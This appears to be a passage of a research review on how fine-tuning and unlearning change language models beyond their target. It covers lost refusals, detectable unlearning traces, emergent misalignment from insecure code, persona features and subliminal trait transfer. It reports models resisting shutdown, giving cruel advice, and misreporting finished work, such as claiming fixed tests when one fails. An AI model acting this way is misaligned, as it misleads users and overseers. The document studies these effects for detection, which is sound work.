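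The effect on other domains depended on which domain the researchers targeted. When they targeted cybersecurity instead, Mistral's refusal rate on safety prompts fell from 94% to 64%, but its rate on bias prompts fell only to 94.5% and its rate on privacy prompts did not change. The pattern roughly matched how much the model's internal representations of the domains overlapped before the intervention. This fits the idea that the effects of training spread furthest between prompts that the model represents similarly.

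Mushtaq and colleagues call the result emergent misalignment, but their measurements support a narrower claim. A model that refuses less often has not necessarily begun to volunteer harmful advice or deceive people.

The study did not measure style, but it tracked the KL divergence between the original and altered Qwen models at the first token of the answer, which also grew in the untargeted domains as training continued. A count of opening phrases would probably have shown the same spread if the prompts came from those domains. The original model would rarely have refused cooking questions, so training could have removed almost no refusals there. A phrase count could also have been misleading for one unsuccessful attempt on Qwen, after which the model refused by producing code.

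### Harmless fine-tuning

A model can stop refusing some harmful requests after fine-tuning on data that contains nothing harmful. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 ordinary prompt-answer pairs in English, then translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on these pairs, which gave them 357 models to test, including the originals. They tested every model on 440 harmful requests in English, and also tested the models tuned in other languages on translations of those requests.

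Fine-tuning on the same content had very different effects. The smallest Gemma originally complied with 30.2% of the harmful English requests. It complied with 65.5% after fine-tuning on English examples and 76.8% after fine-tuning on Hindi ones. A gentler training setting reduced these figures to 44.1% and 44.8%. The smallest Qwen's compliance with harmful requests instead fell from 83.2% to 36.5% after training in Hindi, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged it. After tuning in Portuguese, a larger Gemma complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Changes in general ability did not reliably predict these effects.

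The likely explanation again involves the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that even a small amount of further training can disturb refusals because they depend so heavily on the probabilities of the first few tokens. The style of the training examples can matter too. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless instructions that shared a stylistic pattern, such as asking for a list, and found that the model became more vulnerable to harmful requests with the same pattern. A shared style in the training data could therefore serve as a warning before training begins.

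Hawkins and colleagues did not measure style either, though they noticed that a few answers to English prompts were in the fine-tuning language. A style test would probably have detected most of their altered models, since models readily pick up the style of their training examples. But the size of the stylistic change might have been misleading. In five of the six models, English was among the fine-tuning languages that changed the internal representations most, yet it often changed compliance with harmful requests least. If larger internal changes come with larger changes in style, a test that reported only the size of the stylistic change would have given its highest scores to some of the versions whose refusals had changed least.

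## Traces that unlearning leaves in ordinary answers

The most reliable way to remove a model's knowledge of how to build biological weapons would be to retrain it from scratch without the dangerous texts, but this is impractical for a large model. Developers instead use approximate unlearning methods, which adjust the trained model's weights until it fails questions on the unwanted subject. These methods often leave traces in answers to unrelated questions, although at least one can leave almost no trace in the text itself.

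### Two ways to make a model forget

Unlearning starts with a *forget set* of examples that the model should lose, and usually a *retain set* of ordinary texts that it should handle as before. Training then makes a number called the *loss* as small as possible:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The forget term shrinks as the model loses the unwanted material. The retain term grows if the model changes on ordinary text, and λ sets the balance between the two.

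*RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, scrambles the model's activations when it reads text from the forget set. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a set of multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge. Its two terms are

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·v‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

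Here h(x) is the list of activations at one chosen layer for text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's list for the same text. The vector v is a random direction drawn once before training, and c sets its length. Training moves the activations for a text about viruses towards a meaningless point and holds those for an encyclopedia article in place.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a model's activations before and after RMU. The activations began to differ dramatically at layer 8, the layer used in the loss. The post suggests intuitively that the model injects a large random vector, or "junk", in hazardous contexts. If it did so only in those contexts, its answers on harmless topics such as cooking would hardly change.

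*NPO*, or negative preference optimisation, changes the probabilities of whole answers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from DPO by keeping the rejected answer in each pair and dropping the preferred one. Let r be the probability that the model now gives an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model, called the reference model, gave it. The forget term is then

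L_forget = average of −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With β at 1, cutting r from 1 to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 1.2, but cutting it again to 0.01 lowers the loss by only 0.17. An older method, gradient ascent, minimises the logarithm of the probability itself, so every tenfold cut lowers its loss by the same 2.3, without limit. Training of that kind can end in *catastrophic collapse*, in which the model's general abilities break down. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to the lower bound on its loss. The forget term still does not specify what the model should write in place of the unwanted answer.

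The retain term gives uneven protection. Mushtaq and colleagues had used NPO to weaken Mistral-7B's refusals of general safety requests. When they repeated the training with refusals from the other affected domains as retain data, the refusal rate on cybersecurity rose from 10% to 69.5%, slightly above its original 67%, but the rate on bias rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, far below its original 96.5%.

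### Recognising an unlearned model from unrelated answers

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from an original model or its unlearned version. Guessing would be right half the time. They used RMU and NPO to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP from four models with 7 to 34 billion weights: Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. Some classifiers received the text of the answer, which another language model had converted into a list of numbers. Others received the answering model's activations just before it computed its token probabilities.

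Hazardous questions make this easy, because unlearned models often answer them incoherently. Chen and colleagues also used questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ordinary requests from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. They report that detection can exceed 90% even on such unrelated prompts. According to Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper with more detailed figures, the accuracy depends heavily on the model, the unlearning method and whether the classifier receives text or activations. For models unlearned with RMU, it gives these accuracies for classifiers that received only text:

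| Model and classifier training | Hazardous questions | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, mixed questions | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed questions | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous questions only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |

For Zephyr-7B, the text classifier correctly classified only 54% of answers to the general knowledge questions. Classifiers that received activations were generally right more than 90% of the time on unrelated prompts, for all the models. RMU had therefore changed Zephyr's activations in ways that were easy to detect but barely affected its prose. A developer who compared only the wording of individual answers would probably have concluded that the two versions were the same. Pooling 1,000 independent answers would help a little, since a true rate of 54% would put the result about 2.5 standard errors above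 chance.

NPO was much easier to detect. The text classifier for Zephyr was right 99–100% of the time on every kind of prompt, which Papernotes attributes to a general decline in the quality of the model's answers. The two methods have the same purpose but left stylistic traces of very different sizes in the same model's text, so the size of a trace is a poor guide to how much knowledge a model has lost.

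Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The text results for RMU fit that pattern, but size cannot be the whole explanation, since Zephyr and Llama are almost equally large and detection accuracy on general knowledge was 54% for Zephyr and 79% for Llama. The four models also come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

The third row of the table shows why a classifier's training data needs to include prompts unrelated to hazardous topics. A classifier trained only on answers to hazardous questions can succeed by separating fluent text from incoherent text. That rule is useless on general-knowledge questions, which both versions of the model answer fluently, so accuracy falls almost to chance. Chen and colleagues therefore drew half of the training questions from WMDP and half from MMLU, so that the classifier had to learn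 subtler differences. They then tested it on UltraChat conversations, a kind of prompt absent from its training data. A developer who wants to detect drift in cooking answers should likewise train a classifier on ordinary answers.

A simple measure such as perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, could have missed the trace. Chen and colleagues' conference poster plots the perplexity of Yi-34B's answers as measured by the much older GPT-2. After RMU, the distribution shifted clearly for hazardous questions but barely for unrelated ones, although the text classifier classified 96% of those answers correctly. In an example from Papernotes, a question about methods for grouping data on a map, both versions of Yi-34B gave the same correct answer with a plausible explanation, and a reader could not have told them apart.

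It isn't clear how much of the trace is style rather than content. Scrambling, translating and summarising the answers, as Sun and colleagues did, would be informative here too.

Chen and colleagues looked for the trace inside the models by comparing the two versions along the direction in which activations varied most. With NPO, activations in the final layer had visibly shifted. With RMU, the shift appeared only in earlier layers, near those that the method had modified, and in Yi-34B it appeared in several of them. This fits the text results, since a change that is hard to see by the last layer has less effect on which words the model produces.

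The classifiers transferred to other models with mixed success. The poster describes generalisation as strong, but Papernotes reports that classifiers trained on Llama's activations transferred poorly, while those trained on the other three models did reasonably well. These tests used activations from models unlearned with RMU, so they do not show that a text classifier would work on an unfamiliar model. An outside auditor without the original model would need a classifier that transfers, because they cannot collect labelled examples from both versions. A developer has both versions and can train a new classifier for each comparison.

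Even perfect accuracy would show only that training had changed the model, because the classifiers had just two labels to choose from, "original" and "unlearned". Adding copies of the model fine-tuned on harmless examples to the comparison would show whether the trace is specific to unlearning.

### Working out what a model was made to forget

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the forgotten material itself. They built 258 unlearned models and reported up to 99% accuracy. In the basic test, a version of Llama-2-7B had unlearned one question and its answer, and an attacker had to pick that question out of five. The questions were about either invented authors, whom the model had learned about through fine-tuning, or public figures it knew from pretraining.

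The attacker needs access to the model's weights to reach the 99% figure. For each question, the attacker computes the *gradient*, which describes how changing each weight would alter the model's loss on that question. Unlearning leaves a sharp local bump in the loss around the forgotten question, so the gradient there is unusually large. The best attack compared the gradient's size in the small set of weights added by LoRA with its size in the rest of the network. This attack was still about 98% accurate with 1,000 candidate questions.

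Attacks that used only the model's output did far worse, as these results for five candidates drawn from all topics show:

| What the attacker used | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reading the model's answers | 22.5% |
| The model's loss on each question | 19.8% |
| Change in that loss from the original model | 49.3% |
| Gradients in the original weights only | 32.7% |
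| Gradients in the LoRA weights compared with the rest | 99.0% |

GPT-4 barely beat guessing because the unlearned models still gave plausible answers. This is discouraging for efforts to infer the purpose of training from a model's prose, but GPT-4 saw only the unlearned models' answers, never the original models' answers alongside them. The loss results suggest that such a comparison could help a lot. The unlearned model's loss alone was useless, but the change in loss from the original model identified the right question about half the time.

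The most accurate attack also relied on knowing which weights LoRA had added, which a real investigator might not know. Deepak and colleagues expect their findings to extend to full fine-tuning because the number of LoRA weights made no difference. But this is far from certain, since using gradients in the original weights gave an accuracy of only 32.7%. The main experiments also used only one unlearning method, gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set.

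An investigator who has the weights of both versions may not need a list of candidates. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs unlearned text by looking for tokens whose entries changed in the *embedding layer*, the part of the network that converts tokens into numbers. Chen and colleagues also tried to infer the forgotten subject from outputs alone. According to Papernotes, they could tell whether a question belonged to the forget set with more than 70% accuracy, using statistics such as how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. All of these methods reveal the target of the training, but none tests for changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere.

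### Incoherent text and lost refusals

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project posted on LessWrong, found such changes. It examined six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had trained to forget hazardous biology. The versions made with NPO, and with a variant of it, wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. The NPO version still scored 54.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, because the test compared only the probabilities of the four options and the model never had to write a sentence. A developer who relied on that score could have released a model unable to hold a conversation. Almost any stylistic measure would have caught the failure, and fluency and sentence length are easy to check.

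Changes in refusal are closer to a new character than incoherence is, since incoherence is a loss of ability. The original Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. The version made with IDK-AP, a method that teaches a model to answer forgotten questions with phrases such as "I don't know", refused none of them. Training intended to make the model safer in biology had removed its resistance to harmful requests in general. The RMU version also refused less than the original, while a variant of RMU still refused 98%.

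The fall in refusals is a serious side effect, but it was found in one finished model trained with one method, so another training run might not repeat it. It also does not show an intent to cause harm, since training on new opening phrases may have displaced the ones that begin refusals. A style test on cooking questions might have detected the new openings if they had spread to those answers, but not the fall in refusals.

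A trace of unlearning also doesn't show that the unlearning worked. Fine-tuning the RMU version on school mathematics raised its score on hazardous biology from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. Much of the knowledge had evidently remained in the weights. However, benchmark scores can exaggerate such recoveries. In another experiment, removing part of the RMU version's activations made some wrong answers correct, but only 40% of those answers came with reasoning that supported them.

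### Choosing the direction of the side effect

RMU's random vector has no particular meaning, and Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when a developer replaces it with one that does. In *Beyond forgetting*, they trained a simple classifier to separate true answers from false ones by the model's activations, and used the direction it found as a "truth vector" w. For texts on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, training then moved the activations towards h₀(x) + c·w. In a second method, they removed the part of the activations that pointed along w. The results for Zephyr-7B were:

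| Version | Truthful answers | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Random vector added | 38.4% | 25.6% | 55.9% |
| Truth vector added | 44.9% | 28.2% | 54.9% |
| Truth component removed | 26.1% | 32.9% | 52.0% |

The first column comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks the right answer over a common misconception. Although the forget set concerned only biology and cybersecurity, the choice of vector affected how often the model answered truthfully on everyday subjects. The random vector and the truth vector score almost the same on the standard unlearning checks, shown in the other two columns. A developer who ran only those checks could have made the model more truthful without noticing, and a malicious developer could have made it less truthful.

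A random vector is unlikely to have such an effect by accident, because it is nearly at right angles to any given concept. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them lies within ε of zero with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

provided ε is not too small. Zephyr's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine lies within 0.05 of zero at least 98.8% of the time. This is some reassurance about ordinary RMU, and the small change in the table's second row agrees with it.

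Huu-Tien and colleagues also tried a vector that pointed from negative sentiment to positive. The original Zephyr correctly labelled 82.5% of negative film reviews. With a random vector it labelled 77.1% correctly, and with the sentiment vector only 43.9%. The sentiment vector therefore changed how the model classifies the tone of other people's writing, but this does not necessarily make the model's own prose more cheerful.

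The truthfulness result is the closest this research comes to showing a shift in character. But TruthfulQA mainly measures whether a model repeats popular errors, and the truth vector came from the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. A model can correctly answer that cracking one's knuckles does not cause arthritis and still mislead a customer. Unlearning also raises a separate honesty problem, because a model asked about something it has unlearned can either respond that it lacks the information or make up an answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) examines honesty in unlearned models and divides it into self-knowledge and self-expression.

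These models would make a good test of stylometry, because the versions with the random vector and the truth vector have forgotten roughly the same amount but differ in truthfulness. A researcher could give both the same cooking questions, count words and hedges, measure lengths, and compare several training runs of each. If these measurements distinguished both versions from the original but not from each other, they would be detecting the unlearning but missing the change in truthfulness.

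## Narrow training data that changed behaviour broadly

Huu-Tien and colleagues deliberately made a model more or less truthful by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. A developer can also change a model's character by accident, by training it on examples whose flaw seems confined to one subject. In the best-known case, researchers trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave cruel or illegal advice in ordinary conversation. Researchers have measured the harmful behaviour in these models and know which training caused it, so they can use the models to test whether style changes along with character.

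### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and received code containing a security vulnerability, without comment or warning. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice to people who had asked harmless questions.

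The researchers measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An LLM judge scored each answer for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 about 50%, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Weaker models showed almost no effect.

These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 6% instead of 20% on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. At 6%, a style test that averages over all answers could miss the change. If ordinary answers contained two hedges each and misaligned ones contained none, hedging would fall only from 2 to 1.88 per answer, unless the other 94% of answers had changed too.

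Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model. The first learned from secure code. The second learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance to teach a class. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in the same broad way. The second is the most informative because it learned to write the same code for a different reason. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

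The third comparison distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but their answers to other requests were not malicious. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so counting refusals would have missed most of their misalignment.

### Bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

Style and content seem to have changed together in another experiment by Betley and others. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes how training on outdated names for birds gave a model a nineteenth-century persona, including the belief that it was living in that century. An outdated name is a word choice that also gives evidence of when the writer lived, and the model's behaviour changed in line with that evidence.

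A style test would probably detect such a model easily, since a nineteenth-century writer would use different words from a modern assistant, even in a recipe. But a model that had only learned to imitate old prose might produce the same word counts. Asking the model what year it is can distinguish the two, and Ye and colleagues use this question in their tests for nineteenth-century behaviour. They also note that side effects like these do not always reappear when researchers repeat the training.

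### The persona account

One explanation for both results is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer in pretraining, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. A malicious or careless programmer is more likely than a helpful assistant to put security holes in a customer's program without saying so. Training on such examples could therefore shift the model towards imitating that kind of programmer, even when someone asks for marriage advice.

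Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for signs of such a character inside four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and a comparison copy on sound advice about the same subject. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, while the comparison copies almost never did.

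They then compared the two copies' activations using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of *features*, few of which are active at once. Each feature is labelled based on the texts that activate it most. After training on harmful advice, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions were more active, while features for refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's identity were less active. Most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment and related to things like particular tokens or the structure of a conversation.

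To find out which features affected behaviour, Vetter and colleagues selected 126 that looked relevant and boosted them one at a time in models trained on sound advice. About a fifth of them caused misalignment. Boosting the strongest, which normally activates on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Boosting randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment. How much a feature had changed during training did not predict how much misalignment boosting it caused.

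One of the features that harmful training weakened is labelled "polite uncertainty markers". Boosting it in the version of Gemma 2 9B trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 27.50% to 1.25%. This is the closest connection that any of these studies found between hedging and character. It suggests that a fall in polite hedges might accompany emergent misalignment, but it does not show that counting hedges could detect misalignment. The label is an interpretation of the texts that activate the feature, and the feature may also affect other things.

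Nadaf tested the persona account by looking for the character before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and found that the differences lay largely in the same few directions, which together form a *subspace*.

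Removing a subspace means subtracting the part of the activations that lies in it. If h is the list of activations and v₁ to vₖ are directions of length one at right angles to each other, the new activations are

h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

Nadaf removed the persona directions at every step while training the model on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

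However, the removal was not selective, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on. Its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character rather than a tendency to misbehave. Removing the subspace after training was much less effective, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment. These results all come from one model.

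Nadaf also compared the persona subspace with one built from contrasts in style, such as formal and casual writing. About 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace, but the overlap was still over a hundred times what chance would produce. This suggests that a change of persona would affect style somewhat but wouldn't be mainly a change of style. The comparison used activations, so it doesn't show how much word counts would change.

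### Rival accounts

The main alternative explanation is that training on any narrow data partly overwrites the model's existing alignment, an instance of *catastrophic forgetting*. The bad behaviour would then be left over from pretraining rather than part of a new character the model had adopted. This is plausible because Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

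Some results in open models fit this account. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, only 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The control, an educational version of the same code, was if anything worse, at 4.5–8.0%. In Costa and Vicente (2026), *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, training on secure code lowered the alignment score of Qwen3-235B from 93.1 to 82.1 out of 100, and insecure code lowered it to 61.0. Harmless code therefore caused about a third as large a drop as insecure code. GPT-4o's score, however, rose slightly after training on secure code.

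*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar result with human-written data. Models trained on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted StackOverflow answers to chemistry questions became broadly misaligned, although the downvoted answers had a larger effect. A bad character implied by the training data is a less natural explanation for the effect of the upvoted answers, because readers had approved of them.

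But forgetting cannot explain everything. If it did, a misaligned model would answer much as it did before its alignment training. The same study scored seven misaligned models and their pre-alignment versions on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, and the scores differed significantly for all seven pairs. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only about 0.30, which corresponds to 9% of the variation. Betley and colleagues also found that a base model, which had no assistant training to forget, often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code.

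A third account, from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, is that harmful behaviour simply spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. This account doesn't require the model to take on a new character or lose its alignment. For 822 everyday prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the training prompts. They grouped the prompts by distance and scored the trained model's answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of model and data, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Because this correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, it would overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

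Li and colleagues did not find this pattern when they instructed models to act evil or showed them examples of evil answers. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the averages combine very different results across models. With an evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 for one model, close to that of its fine-tuned version, and +0.69 for another. Their result counts against a persona that is equally strong on all prompts, but a persona that training has tied to certain kinds of prompt could produce the same pattern.

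Small changes to a question can greatly change a model's harm score. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of the eight standard questions, average harm scores varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A developer who tests only one wording of each question could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a change in the model, or miss a real change.

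### What researchers have measured of these models' style

None of these studies seems to have counted hedges or sarcastic phrases in the models' answers. Vetter and colleagues found a sarcasm feature in the activations, but nobody knows how much more sarcastic the text became. However, there are measurements of three related things: code-like answers, coherence and the use of extreme ratings.

The most obvious stylistic change is answering in code. Betley and colleagues found that a base model trained on either secure or insecure code responded to every question with code, so they had to rewrite their questions as parts of a web application. This sometimes made it impossible to separate style from content. For example, one answer was a line of code that would display "join my cult", which is both a security hole and a misaligned answer.

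In all 12 of Vetter and colleagues' comparisons, the model trained on harmful advice also gave incoherent answers more often than the one trained on sound advice, on average about 10% of the time compared with 3%. A fluency test might therefore detect these models, but it would be detecting their incoherence rather than their misalignment. When the researchers reduced misalignment by changing individual features, incoherence did not fall.

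*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that lost ability can look like a change in behaviour on common tests. It also reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours changed, so even a style measure that tracked the overall rate perfectly could not tell a model that had become deceptive from one that had become reckless.

Costa and Vicente measured something between style and opinion. They had models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating each question ten times. They also gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. The share of its answers at either end of the scale was:

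| Questionnaire | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |

The insecure version gave all-or-nothing answers more often on both questionnaires, whichever character it was playing. Harmless code produced 29 points of the 54-point rise in the first row. Without the secure version for comparison, a developer might have attributed the whole rise to misalignment. In the second row, harmless code produced no rise, so the amount of harmless drift can differ between sets of questions.

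Repeated answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability also appeared after harmless training. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge did not fall detectably. Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as making its own character darker.

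### Separating copied style from a new persona

Models readily pick up the style of their training examples, but the educational control can help a developer distinguish copied style from signs of a new persona. Its answers contain the same code as the insecure version's, so a style the model merely copied should appear about equally after training on either. If GPT-4o became more sarcastic only after training on the unexplained insecure code, copying would be an unlikely reason, because the training answers contained no sarcasm.

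Suppose a developer asks the original GPT-4o, the insecure version and the educational version 1,000 questions about everyday life. The original includes code in 1% of its answers, and both trained versions include it in 12%. Mocking phrases appear in 1% of answers from the original and the educational version, and in 9% from the insecure version. The code is almost certainly a habit copied from the training data, while the mockery might be a sign of a new persona and would justify reading the answers. These figures are invented, and no published study has made this comparison. The comparison would be less useful for a model such as Qwen2.5-14B, where the educational version was misaligned too.

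Style can influence when a persona appears, so the two cannot always be separated. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they asked it to reply in a code format, such as JSON or a Python string. Li and colleagues instead changed the format of the training data, rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice without altering the content. Misalignment fell in both cases, by an average of 52.5%, so neither format was always more harmful.

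The length of training answers can also distort a result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore its alignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, which suggests that the apparent lasting effect of the safe examples was largely due to the difference in length.

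The phrasing of the training text may matter as well. Vetter and colleagues collected web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination. They turned the pages into answers, keeping the human wording, and fine-tuned models on them. This produced plenty of incoherence but little misalignment. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages raised misalignment to as much as 11%, with little incoherence. The human answers from StackOverflow did cause misalignment, perhaps because people originally wrote them as answers.

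### Business-skills training in Claude Opus 4.7

Side effects of this kind have also appeared in a commercial product. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem became apparent only after the model's release. Unlike the insecure code, the examples in this dataset looked like ordinary training data. Anthropic left this part of the training out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8.

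Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Opus 4.8, describes the model as markedly more honest when it works on tasks by itself. For example, it was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. Opus 4.8 differs from the earlier version in many ways, so this improvement does not show how much harm the business-skills data had done.

Leaving the training out may also have had a drawback, because it had covered resistance to adversarial agents. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than its predecessor to *prompt injection*, in which text in a web page or file tries to give the model new instructions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi considers the missing training the likely cause. Anthropic's safeguards removed this difference in practice.

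This kind of dishonesty would be hard to detect from style. After a programming task, a model might write "I have fixed the function and updated the tests" when one test still fails. The sentence is misleading because it leaves out the failure, but an honest model could write the same sentence if everything worked. A reader would have to check the report against the code.

### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

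Researchers found most of the known cases by accident or built them by hand, so Ye and colleagues automated the search. They wanted ordinary-looking datasets that changed a model's behaviour outside their apparent subject, in ways a reader could not easily predict. They chose eight target behaviours: encouraging self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed, answering as if in the nineteenth century, preferring academic careers, and siding with the Trisolarans, the alien invaders in a series of science-fiction novels.

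In one of their methods, a language model writes a description of a possible dataset and another model turns it into about 150 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tune a small Qwen model on these, measure the target behaviour, and have a language model revise the most promising descriptions. After many rounds, stricter judges check the results. All their methods together produced 9,119 candidates, of which 6,575 passed. Of those that passed, 72% also raised the target behaviour in all five other models the researchers tried. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

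Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict which of the eight behaviours each would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they compared the predictions with those of GPT-5.6, a frontier model:

| What counted as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
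| Only the behaviour it was designed to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Chance accuracy is as high as 50% in the first row because many datasets caused several behaviours. This also makes GPT-5.6's 86% less impressive. When the model did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored 67%, slightly better than the researchers. The second row is a better measure of skill. The model did much better than the researchers on it but was still wrong 43% of the time.

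Ye and colleagues believe that the small model originally answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with them. If so, resistance to shutdown may have been so common because the model began to express opinions it would not have expressed before, and the increase may have had little to do with a wish to survive. A developer who saw the disclaimers disappear would be right to look further, but could not tell from that alone what the new answers contained.

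One of the datasets meant to make a model act distressed consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress. It looked as natural as real training data, and none of the three language models that Ye and colleagues used as auditors guessed its effect. The model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. Counting uses of "sorry" would easily detect this, provided the test prompts included criticism.

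### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also change a model's behaviour without containing anything about the trait that a person could recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this *subliminal learning* in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any output that contained anything but numbers and basic punctuation, they fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable shift.

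Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of teachers trained on secure or educational code. Training a student on the insecure-code teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems raised the rate to about 8%, even though an LLM judge had removed every solution that seemed suspicious.

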